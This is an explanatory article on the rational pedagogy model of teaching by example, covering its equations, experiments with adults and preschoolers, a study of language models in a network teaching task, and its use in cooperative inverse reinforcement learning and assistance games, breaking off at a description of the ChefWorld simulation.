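# The rational pedagogy model of teaching and its use in assistance games

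## How a teacher and a learner reason about each other

The rational pedagogy model is a mathematical account of teaching by example. The teacher knows a concept and chooses examples by predicting what the learner will conclude from them. The learner knows that she chooses them this way and interprets them accordingly. The cognitive scientists Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman presented a preliminary version at the 2008 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out the full model and tested it in three experiments with people. Researchers later adopted the idea for assistance games, in which a robot must learn what a human wants while helping her. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, they did so because the human's best actions in such a game often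 also teach the robot, and the robot's best responses treat those actions as teaching.

### Why it matters how examples are chosen

The model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each a candidate for the concept, and gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h) before he sees anything. After seeing data d (one or more examples), his belief in h becomes

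$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The term P(d|h), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing exactly those examples if h is true. It depends on both the concept and who or what produced the examples, and most of the model follows from this second dependence. The denominator makes the beliefs add up to one.

A room contains ten objects: two cats, three other animals and five pieces of furniture. A learner hears an unfamiliar word and thinks it means either "cat" or "animal", each equally likely. Someone points at one of the cats and says the word applies to it. How likely should the learner now think each meaning is?

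Under weak sampling, the speaker picked an object at random from the whole room and then labelled it correctly. She had a 1 in 10 chance of picking that cat whichever meaning is right, so the learner stays at even odds. Under strong sampling, she picked at random from the things the word applies to. The probability of picking the cat is then 1/2 if the word means "cat" and 1/5 if it means "animal", so the learner's belief in "cat" rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. In general, strong sampling favours small concepts because each member of a small concept is more likely to be picked.

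Neither assumption accounts for a speaker's wish to be understood. A speaker who wanted to convey "animal" could have pointed at a dog, which would have ruled out "cat". Under pedagogical sampling, the teacher picks examples that help the learner infer the right concept, so her failure to point at a dog is also evidence against "animal". The strength of that evidence depends on how she chooses examples, which the model's equations specify.

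Acting to achieve a goal differs from acting to teach, and the difference matters a good deal for robots. Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, illustrate it with a box that has two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. Considered only as physical evidence, this leaves three explanations equally likely: button A works the light, button B does, or it takes both. If Bob knows how the box works and just wants light, his pressing both suggests that both are necessary, since he could have pressed just A if A alone were enough. If he picks evenly among the presses that work, the probability that both are necessary is 1/2, and the other two explanations get 1/4 each. If Bob is instead showing an onlooker how the box works, the onlooker can be close to certain that it takes both buttons, because Bob would not have given such a confusing demonstration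 if he knew that one was enough.

### The two equations

The teacher's half of the model is a rule for choosing data:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

In words, the better an example would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, the more often she uses it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": work out the right-hand side for every possible example, then divide by the total. The learner's half is Bayes' rule with the teacher's rule as the likelihood:

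$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Each equation contains the other's output, so neither can be solved alone. A solution is a pair of rules that satisfies both at once.

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors examples that would make the learner more confident in the correct concept. At α = 0 she ignores the learner's beliefs and chooses uniformly among the examples that are true of the concept, so random sampling is a special case of the model. At α = 1 she chooses each example in proportion to the belief it would produce, so she is twice as likely to choose an example that would leave the learner 80% sure as one that would leave him 40% sure. Shafto and colleagues fixed α at 1 for every result in their paper. As α goes to infinity, she chooses only the best example, or chooses evenly among the best if several tie. Assistance-game researchers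 use a closely related rule to describe how a human chooses actions.

The teacher varies her examples rather than always picking the best one, because which example is best depends on her beliefs about the learner, and those may be wrong. He may have different priors or consider hypotheses she hasn't thought of. If she always picked the example she rated highest, a mistaken belief would make her send the same poor example every time. By choosing among all the examples she expects to work reasonably well, she will probably send some that work for the actual learner.

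That was an informal argument in 2014, but later work supports it. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved that small differences between the teacher's and the learner's assumptions produce only small differences in how they teach and learn. They also proved that a large exponent magnifies those differences. (Their exponent acts once, on the starting probabilities, while the 2014 exponent acts at every round, but it plays the same role.) At the extreme, the teacher and the learner each settle on the single best way of matching examples to hypotheses, and if they disagree about which matching is best, the learner can misread every example. In simulations with 50 hypotheses and 50 possible examples, mismatched assumptions harmed communication more as the exponent rose. When the assumptions do match, though, a teacher with a higher exponent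 communicates better.

In the room with the cats, suppose that α is 1, that the teacher shows only objects the word applies to, and that she first assumes the learner expects strong sampling. If she means "animal", showing a cat would leave him with a belief of only 2/7 in "animal", while showing any of the three other animals would make him certain. So she picks each cat with probability 0.08 rather than 0.2. A learner who knows this and sees a cat believes "cat" with probability 0.86, up from 0.71. If the teacher takes this new belief into account, a cat becomes an even worse way to teach "animal". Repeating the calculation drives the learner's belief in "cat" after seeing a cat towards 1.

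### The line game by hand

In their appendix, Shafto and colleagues work through a small case they call the line game. The teacher has a line segment in mind and shows the learner two points, each labelled as inside or outside it. Their version has six possible segments and twelve labelled pairs, which fits a line of three cells: the segments are {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}, and each of the three pairs of cells can be labelled in four ways. The recalculation below uses this set-up, with equal priors and α = 1.

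The reasoning starts with a teacher who picks at random among the pairs that are true of her segment. Every segment has three such pairs, so each gets probability 1/3. For the full segment {1,2,3} they are "1 and 2 in", "1 and 3 in" and "2 and 3 in". A learner who sees "1 and 2 in" can't tell {1,2,3} from {1,2}, so he gives the right answer a probability of 1/2. The same goes for "2 and 3 in", which also fits {2,3}. But "1 and 3 in" fits only the full segment, so it makes him certain.

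The teacher then responds to that learner. The three pairs have weights of 1/2, 1 and 1/2, and dividing by their total of 2 gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. She now favours the two end points, as most people probably would.

Next, the learner adjusts to how the teacher now chooses pairs, the teacher adjusts to how he now interprets them, and they repeat this until nothing changes, which is a fixed point. The table gives the probability that the teacher uses each pair after one step and at the fixed point. Where a pair fits two segments, the two probabilities are listed in the same order as the segments.

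| Labelled pair | Segments it fits | After one step | At the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in, 2 in | {1,2} / {1,2,3} | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 1 in, 2 out | {1} | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 out, 2 in | {2} / {2,3} | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 1 out, 2 out | {3} | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 in, 3 in | {1,2,3} | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in, 3 out | {1} / {1,2} | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0 / 0.50 |
| 1 out, 3 in | {3} / {2,3} | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0 / 0.50 |
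| 1 out, 3 out | {2} | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 in, 3 in | {2,3} / {1,2,3} | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 2 in, 3 out | {2} / {1,2} | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 2 out, 3 in | {3} | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 out, 3 out | {1} | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the row "1 in, 3 out", the labels don't settle whether cell 2 belongs to the segment, so a learner who assumes random examples considers {1} and {1,2} equally likely. But a teacher who means {1} has two other pairs that identify it outright, while a teacher who means {1,2} has none. The probability that the first teacher chooses the ambiguous pair therefore falls from 0.33 to 0.20 and eventually to 0, while the second teacher becomes more likely to choose it. At the fixed point, the learner is certain that "1 in, 3 out" means {1,2}, even though the labels alone are still consistent with {1}.

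*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) measures success by the average probability that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher meant. In the line game, this average rises from 2/3, when the teacher chooses at random and the learner assumes this, to 5/6 at the fixed point.

A fixed-point teacher paired with a learner who still assumes random examples gets 3/4, so half of the improvement does not depend on the learner reasoning about the teacher. A random teacher paired with a fixed-point learner gets 2/3, no better than if he had taken her examples at face value. He becomes better at recognising {1,2} but worse at recognising {1}, because he confidently picks the wrong segment whenever the random teacher describes {1} as "1 in, 3 out".

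### Several fixed points, and how the start selects one

The two equations usually have more than one solution, so teaching that is rational in this sense need not be the best available. The line game has a family of solutions. In one, each of the twelve pairs means a single segment, so the learner is right every time. For instance, "1 in, 2 in" means {1,2} and "2 in, 3 in" means {1,2,3}. This code satisfies both equations because neither party gains by departing from it. So does its mirror image, in which "2 in, 3 in" means {2,3} and "1 in, 2 in" means {1,2,3}. A random start favours neither code, so the iteration ends exactly halfway between them and stops at 5/6, with some pairs still ambiguous.

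To get a single prediction, the modeller must specify where the reasoning starts. Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who samples examples at random, using weak sampling where examples from outside the concept are possible and strong sampling where they are not. This is a natural choice because it is how one would describe the situation if nobody were teaching, but it is still an assumption beyond the rationality of the teacher and learner.

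Later work explains how the teacher's starting probabilities determine the fixed point that the two updates reach. If these probabilities are written as a table with a row for each example and a column for each hypothesis, then with equal priors and α = 1, the learner's update divides every row by its sum and the teacher's update divides every column by its sum. Yang and colleagues pointed out that this alternation is Sinkhorn scaling, a procedure already well known in mathematics. Dividing a whole row or column by a number doesn't change certain ratios in the table. In a block of two rows and two columns, for example, the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other stays the same. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that two square starting tables lead to the same fixed point exactly when these ratios agree.

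We can use the same connection to determine whether the back-and-forth converges. Yang and colleagues proved that it does for square tables if every hypothesis can be paired with its own example that fits it. They also showed that the learner always ends up right if there is only one way to pair them all. Wang and colleagues then proved convergence for tables of any shape, including the twelve-by-six line game, and the 2019 theory of cooperative communication extended the result to unequal priors. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the scheme to several rounds of teaching. In each round, the learner updates his beliefs, and the teacher and learner rescale their table again.

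Convergence can be slow. The simplest case has two examples, one that fits both hypotheses and one that fits only the second. Much as in the line game, the learner comes to take the ambiguous example as a sign of the first hypothesis, but his remaining doubt after k rounds is 1/(2k), so after ten rounds he is only 95% sure. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowness to entries that start above zero and must shrink to zero. The line game has two such entries. After ten rounds, its teacher still uses "1 in, 3 out" for {1} about 6% of the time, although this share approaches zero with more rounds.

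All of these proofs concern α = 1. For other values, the most useful results come from linguistics, where the Rational Speech Act framework describes a speaker and a listener with the same pair of equations, plus an optional penalty for each utterance. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, showed that for any α, each round of reasoning never lowers a weighted sum of how well the listener understands and how random the speaker's choices are. Since the sum has an upper limit, its value converges. But understanding is only one part of the sum, so the listener can understand less after more reasoning, which earlier researchers had assumed could not happen.

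The basic case they analyse has equally likely meanings, as many utterances as meanings, no costs, and every utterance at least slightly applicable to every meaning. In this case, as α rises past 1, the optimal speaker changes from one who picks utterances at random to one whom the listener always understands. Shafto and colleagues set α to exactly 1, so their predictions may not carry over unchanged to a slightly different value.

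### An outcome, and how people might reach it

People presumably don't go through ten rounds of "she thinks that I think" before pointing at a cat, and Shafto and colleagues don't claim that they do. They offer the iteration as one way to understand the equations, and say that the model describes where the reasoning ends up, which people may reach without explicit recursion. A habit such as marking the corners of a shape could produce the same behaviour with almost no mental effort. Shafto and colleagues aim to work out what a rational teacher and learner would do, and then see how closely people match it.

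This is a reasonable position, but it makes the fixed point harder to test, because a model that stops after one or two rounds often makes similar predictions. Many related models stop there. In Wang and colleagues' 2019 comparison, the 2014 model runs to convergence, the Rational Speech Act models run for one or two rounds, and the 2017 model that brought these ideas into assistance games runs for one round.

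Evidence from language is mixed on how many rounds of reasoning best match people's behaviour. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared their models with data from an online game in which people heard a short description and guessed which of several objects the speaker meant. The fit improved over the first few rounds of reasoning and then got worse, and the standard version did best with a single round and α = 0.9. For number words, more rounds work better. Taken literally, "two of the apples are red" is also true when all three are. After one round, the listener is right only half the time on average, while the converged model gives each number word its exact meaning, which Wang and colleagues report is closer to what people do.

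## Experiments on how people teach and learn from examples

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with what they call teaching games, in which some people know a concept and pick examples to teach it, while others see examples and guess the concept. Nobody had a live partner, and learners often saw examples that the experimenters had made up and attributed to a teacher. The concepts were simple. The modellers kept α at 1 throughout instead of tuning it to fit the results, which leaves open how strongly people favour the better examples.

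### What people choose to show

The rectangle game extends the line game to two dimensions. Seventy-three undergraduates at the University of Louisville took part, and 18 taught. A teacher saw a rectangle on a square board and clicked on two points, which the computer marked as inside or outside. The model predicts that a teacher who picks two inside points will put them in opposite corners to show how far the rectangle extends. Teachers should put an outside point just beyond the boundary, where it rules out slightly larger rectangles.

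Teachers favored the corners for points inside the rectangle and the nearest band for points outside it. After an adjustment for area, 0.87 of the inside points were in the corners and 0.13 were in the rest of the rectangle. Of the outside points, 0.97 were in the band nearest the rectangle, 0.03 were in the middle band and none were in the outermost band.

In the second game, 28 Berkeley undergraduates looked at 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 mm long. Most of the lines were close to the average length. They then picked three cards to teach someone else how the lengths were distributed, and nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. The analysis counted the six shortest lines as short and the six longest as long. By that definition, three cards drawn at random would give this combination only about 18% of the time.

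The third game was about cause and effect. Thirty Louisville students saw diagrams of three variables, with arrows showing which variables tended to switch on which others. They chose two variables to switch on for a learner who couldn't see the arrows. In a chain, the first variable switches on the second, which switches on the third, and the best choice under the model is to switch on the first and then the second. There are six possible pairs, counting those that repeat a variable. For each of the three kinds of diagram, how often people chose each pair correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.97. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a correlation over six points comes out high if the model predicts one popular pair correctly, but the teachers clearly weren't choosing at random.

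Good examples sometimes lie well inside a category. Shafto and colleagues also revisited a 1997 experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, in which people taught categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Neighbouring semicircles were hard to tell apart, and teachers mostly picked members of the category well away from the boundary. The model reproduces this broad pattern if the learner sees the shapes imprecisely, because the learner might then mistake a borderline example for a non-member. This supports the model, although the modellers added the imprecision after the results were known.

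None of this establishes that teachers work out what a learner will think, because a habit of marking corners would produce the same clicks. Brain scans provide some evidence that teachers do consider the learner. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people while they chose examples to help learners answer abstract multiple-choice questions. They found that brain regions associated with thinking about other minds were involved in representing what the learner believed.

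### What learners conclude

The line-length game gives the clearest evidence about learners because it varied how the examples were actually chosen separately from how learners believed they were chosen. Eighty-four people each saw three cards and rated how likely nine new lines were to belong to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked, and others saw random ones. Independently, some were told that a teacher had picked the cards, and others were told that the draw was random.

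Learners who believed a teacher had picked their cards generalised less widely, whichever cards they saw. This makes sense if a teacher picks the longest and shortest cards to mark the limits of the category. People who saw random cards but thought a teacher had picked them generalised most narrowly. Random cards tend to bunch together, and these learners took the bunching as a hint about the category's range. The model predicted this mistake and the order of all four groups.

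The other two games gave less clear results. In each, one group taught before learning, another only learned from a supposed teacher, and a control group learned without a teacher. The table shows which of the model's seven predicted effects appeared in each group.

| Predicted effect on the learner | Taught first | Only learned | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inside points: both are in corners | Yes | Yes | No |
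| One inside and one outside: the inside point is in a corner | Yes, weakly | Opposite | Opposite |
| Outside points are near the boundary | Yes | Yes | No |
| One variable switched on twice, everything comes on both times: common cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everything comes on, then a second variable switches on nothing: common cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One variable switched on twice, everything comes on only once: common cause | Yes | No | No |
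| Two variables switched on in turn, everything comes on both times: chain | Yes | No | No |

A common cause is a variable that directly switches on both of the others. In the fourth row, all the variables come on both times, so the system could be a common cause or a chain. But a teacher with a chain in mind would have used her second turn on the middle variable, so her choice to repeat the first variable suggests a common cause.

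Learners who had taught first showed all seven effects, while those who had not taught showed four. In the second row, the learners who had not taught drew rectangles with the inside point away from the corners significantly more often than the model allows. The positive result for those who had taught is also fragile, because it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

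The control groups weren't quite as clean as Shafto and colleagues suggest. They write that the controls showed none of the predicted effects, but the fifth row is an exception. In direct comparisons on the two ambiguous cases (the fourth and fifth rows), people who had taught had a clearly stronger preference for a common cause than controls did. The difference between controls and people who had only learned just missed significance (p = 0.054). In the rectangle game, the controls chose their own points and asked whether each was inside, so they saw different examples as well as hearing a different story.

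### Why teaching first might help

Shafto and colleagues suggest that teaching gives people stored answers they can reuse as learners. Working out what a teacher would show for every possible concept, given what she expects the learner to think, takes a lot of effort. Someone who has just picked points for thirty rectangles already has a rough idea of which points go with which rectangles, so as a learner he can recall what he would have shown instead of reasoning from scratch. If this is right, people should match the model best in areas where they have taught before.

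The idea is plausible, and familiarity with the materials probably doesn't fully explain the benefit of teaching first. In the rectangle game, the learners who had not taught first looked through the same set of rectangles. In the causal game, they practised choosing variables to switch on, but to find out how a system worked rather than to explain it. However, neither experiment measured stored answers, and teaching might help in a simpler way, such as by reminding people that teachers have reasons for their choices.

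The model's equation for the learner fits people best just after they have been teachers, which is a difficulty for the model. Learners who have not taught first seem to pick up the obvious hints but miss the subtler ones.

### What a teacher leaves out

Even young children infer that if a teacher knows how something works and wants to explain it, anything she doesn't show is probably not there. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) derived this inference from the model's two equations in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* and tested it on 85 preschoolers in a science museum.

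They built a toy out of coloured pipes, with four functions that a child could not easily guess. Pulling a tube made it squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a small pad played notes, and two adjoining tubes had mirrors inside. In the teaching condition, the experimenter told the child she would show how her toy worked, then made it squeak. In a second condition, she did the same but stopped immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she pretended to have just found the toy and to have made it squeak by accident. The remaining children saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

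| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration by a teacher | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Demonstration, then an interruption | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Accidental squeak | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The interrupted demonstration is the most informative comparison because these children saw exactly the same lesson, except that the teacher might have had more to show. The uninterrupted lesson was misleading, since a helpful teacher with enough time would have demonstrated all four of the toy's functions. The children who saw it made a reasonable inference, but they made fewer discoveries because the teacher was not behaving as they assumed.

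A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the effect depends on the teacher addressing the child directly. Other researchers had proposed that eye contact and the use of a child's name put children into a special mode of learning. The model instead implies that the effect depends on whom the teacher has in mind when she chooses her examples, so a child who overhears a lesson meant for someone with similar knowledge should draw the same conclusions as the pupil.

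Of the toy's three other functions, children who had the lesson themselves found 0.50 on average, those who overheard it given to another child found 0.75, and those who overheard it given to their parent found 1.31. A last group, who watched the experimenter make the toy squeak while remarking to herself that she liked doing it, found 1.00. This resembles the contrast between Bob wanting light and Bob giving a demonstration, since an action done for its own sake didn't narrow the children's search as a lesson did. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that children may simply have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although they learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

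A later preschool study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, also used a new toy with four functions. Teaching cues made children explore the target function more deeply, but they tried fewer other actions only if the instruction came with a demonstration of that function. This fits the model's explanation, because without a demonstration the teacher hasn't chosen anything to show, so the child can't infer anything from what the teacher left out.

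### Do teachers use rules of thumb?

*The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026), a review in the journal *Evolutionary Anthropology*, argues that traditional accounts confuse what teaching is for with how teachers do it. Some animals teach by following simple rules, and people may sometimes do the same. The 2014 model allows for this, but a rule of thumb may stop working when the situation changes, whereas a teacher who reasons about the learner would adjust.

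*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with specific rules. In the experiment, 151 teachers made ten-bead necklaces in two colours, each designed to teach a learner three short patterns. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0001100011 and 0000000111 both contain all three patterns, but a learner could divide the first into 46 wrong sets of patterns and the second into only 13, so the model favours the second.

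People also made simpler necklaces than random choice would produce, and the model fitted their choices better than random sampling did. Here Ham and colleagues estimated α separately for each teacher rather than fixing it at 1. They also tested two rules that involve no reasoning about the learner, one to make the necklace simple and the other to lay the patterns out in order from the left. Neither rule alone did as well as the model, and the best account combined the model with the left-to-right preference.

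A second experiment gave single necklaces to 295 learners. They recovered the patterns better from the model's necklaces than from random ones, and best from necklaces that people had made. Human teachers evidently knew something about human learners that the model left out, perhaps that learners read a necklace from left to right. The teachers may well have been reasoning about the learner rather than following a rule of thumb, but with a more accurate picture of the learner than the modellers had supplied.

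The evidence that people teach by rules of thumb is stronger in a task designed to reveal them. In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) found that some people's choices fitted reasoning about what the learner knows, while others' fitted less demanding rules. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to *July 2026* (2026), a news post from Niv Lab, the Princeton laboratory behind the paper.

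The task uses a network of circles worth different numbers of points. A learner starts at the top and moves down along connections, collecting points, but he knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the path he took, and can reveal one connection before he tries again. In one practice example, the learner's path earns 4 points. The second-to-last circle on that path also connects to a circle worth 3, and revealing that connection would raise his score to 6. He evidently didn't know about it, or he would have used it.

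The best possible teacher applies that logic to everything the learner might or might not know. Let K be a set of connections he may know, and V(K) the most points he can earn with them. The value of revealing connection x is then

$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{path})\,\big[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\big]$$

She works out how likely each K is, given that the learner took the best path he knew, and uses those probabilities to average how much x would help him. The main rule of thumb, which is much easier, is to reveal the connection whose two circles are worth the most. It picks the right connection in the practice example, but fails if the learner knows no way to reach those circles.

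The network task differs from the 2014 model in two ways. The model's teacher in the rectangle game already knows which hypotheses the learner is considering and how likely he thinks each one is, whereas most of the teacher's work in the network task is finding out what the learner knows. The learner in the network task also adds the revealed connection to his map and plans again without asking why the teacher chose it, so there is no second equation and no back-and-forth to converge. The results therefore can't show whether people reach the fixed point, but they do bear on the more basic question of whether a teacher predicts the effect of her choice on the learner at all.

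Many people apparently don't reason about the learner when they teach, but they can be nudged to. Two preregistered follow-ups varied the networks and the help teachers received. In the second, teachers who practised on networks where the rule of thumb worked relied on it more, and then did worse on networks where it failed. Asking teachers to mark three connections the learner probably didn't know improved their choices, even after the prompt was removed. Asking them to mark connections between high-value circles led them to use the rule more. So the same person may reason about a learner in one setting and not in another, depending partly on whether the effort has been worthwhile.

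### Language models in the same task

Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave the network task to twelve language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each run covered 40 networks, with no feedback. People's scores had formed two clusters, a higher one for those who reasoned about the learner and a lower one for those who used rules. Most of the language models scored in the higher range, and the Bayes-optimal teacher described above fit most of them best. They also tended to struggle with the same networks as people did. A few models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had more mixed results.

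The prompts that helped people did not reliably help the models. When asked to mark connections the learner probably didn't know, the models generally marked sensible ones, but their later teaching did not consistently improve. Several models got worse after practising with prompts, especially the prompt about high-value circles. People may benefit because they avoid reasoning about the learner when it is tiring and the prompt makes them do it, while models may already do something equivalent and so have little to gain.

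The evidence shows only that a model does something equivalent to reasoning about what the learner knows. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a rule of thumb and the optimal teacher often pick the same connection, so a model could have learned to turn paths and points directly into good advice without representing the learner's knowledge. Distinguishing the two would require tests with networks on which every likely shortcut fails, or with learners who don't plan in the expected way. The high-scoring people could also have used a shortcut.

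## From teaching examples to assistance games

The teachers in these experiments wanted only to be understood. Someone working with a robot usually wants a practical result, such as a meal, and cares what the robot believes only because its beliefs affect that result.

### Learning what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a person's reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, from her behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. IRL usually assumes that the person pursues her reward directly and at least approximately well.

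*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with relying on IRL to make robots helpful. A robot that watches someone make her morning coffee might learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to earn reward for her. The harder problem is that IRL assumes she behaves efficiently, which rules out teaching. Making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

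Their alternative is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is the human's objective. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both see the state and each other's actions. Both act to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

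These rules contain no bonus for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach because a robot that knows what she wants will earn more of the reward they share.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-move game. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely.

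A human who acts as if she were alone makes two of whichever item she prefers. She has no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour makes 90 more staples if she makes two staples, 90 more paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

Now suppose she anticipates the robot's response, and that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1 and the robot's are worth 50, for a total of 51. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own move but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

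Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, so she makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). The robot's best responses stay the same when she switches to this behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. The behaviour that IRL assumes is therefore not the best way to act with a robot that uses IRL.

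The benefit is small in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.3, because her behaviour changes for only 11% of them. Her action shows the robot what to make without revealing θ exactly. For example, she makes two staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.3, because the robot should make 90 staples either way. A robot that knew θ exactly would make 50 of each when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, which is almost the same range in which she makes one of each, so the robot would gain very little from knowing more than her action shows.

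Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid. The robot then had to collect rewards alone from a random starting point. In their example, a human who simply pursued reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A human who took the robot's learning into account visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations, even though it still interpreted them using IRL.

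The robot learned best from these demonstrations when it expected the human to be somewhat unreliable. It could learn nothing from her path if it expected random behaviour, and it couldn't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path if it expected perfect behaviour.

### From the learner's belief to the team's reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best pair of strategies can be found by imagining a single planner who instructs both the human and the robot before the human learns θ. The planner might tell the human to chop tomatoes if she wants soup and slice bread if she wants a sandwich. The robot knows these instructions, so it can tell from her action which meal she wants. Real people have not agreed on such instructions with their robots, and they wouldn't follow them perfectly.

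Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, took this problem to the rational pedagogy model, which offered a noisy teacher and a way for actions to acquire meaning without prior agreement. Their solution has four equations. The first describes a Boltzmann-rational human:

$$\pi_\theta(a_H \mid a_R) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\theta(a_H, a_R)\big)$$

Q is the total reward the team can expect if her objective is θ, she takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R. It also depends on the state of the world and on the robot's current belief b, which the notation omits. The better an action is for the team, the more likely she is to choose it. Like α in the 2014 model, β sets how strongly she favours the better options. At β = 1, if one action is worth one unit of reward more than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

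The robot then updates its belief using Bayes' rule, with her choice rule as the likelihood:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_\theta(a_H \mid a_R)\, b(\theta)$$

To choose its own action, the robot averages Q over the objectives she might have and the actions she might take, then picks the action with the highest average:

$$a_R^{*} = \arg\max_{a_R} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \sum_{a_H} \pi_\theta(a_H \mid a_R)\, Q_\theta(a_H, a_R)$$

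The last equation is a Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q_\theta(a_H, a_R) = r_\theta(a_H, a_R) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q'_\theta(a_H', a_R')\big]$$

The primes mark the next turn. Q′ depends on the robot's new belief b′, so an action can be valuable because of what it teaches the robot. But b′ depends on how the robot interprets the action. That interpretation depends on how the human chooses actions, which in turn depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game. Nothing follows the last turn, so Q there is the immediate reward. At each earlier turn, they look for a fixed point at which the human's choices and the robot's interpretation are consistent with each other.

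The connection to the 2014 model is easier to see after rewriting the teacher's rule. Any positive number P raised to the power α equals exp(α log P), so

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \log P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\big)$$

Replacing α with β, and the logarithm of the learner's belief with Q, gives the human's rule in the assistance game. Shafto and colleagues' teacher values the learner's belief in the right hypothesis for its own sake, whereas the human in the assistance game values the team's expected reward, so she teaches only when teaching increases that reward. If the robot would do the same thing whatever it learned, or if a clear signal would lose more reward than it gained, she simply does the task.

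The substitution also changes what the coefficient means. Doubling every reward affects her choices in the same way as doubling β, so β is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards and has no natural value comparable to α = 1.

Fisac and colleagues add two assumptions about what the human knows. The first is that she can track the robot's belief, either by calculating it or by inferring it from what the robot does, with the noise in her choices representing her errors. The second is that she sees the robot's action before choosing her own, which they justify on the grounds that people can usually predict a robot's movement once it has begun. The first assumption seems more demanding, since many people in the network experiments didn't spontaneously consider what a learner knew.

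### How waiting can mean soup

They tested the equations in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. They earn a reward only if they make the dish the human wants, and she can't tell the robot directly which dish that is.

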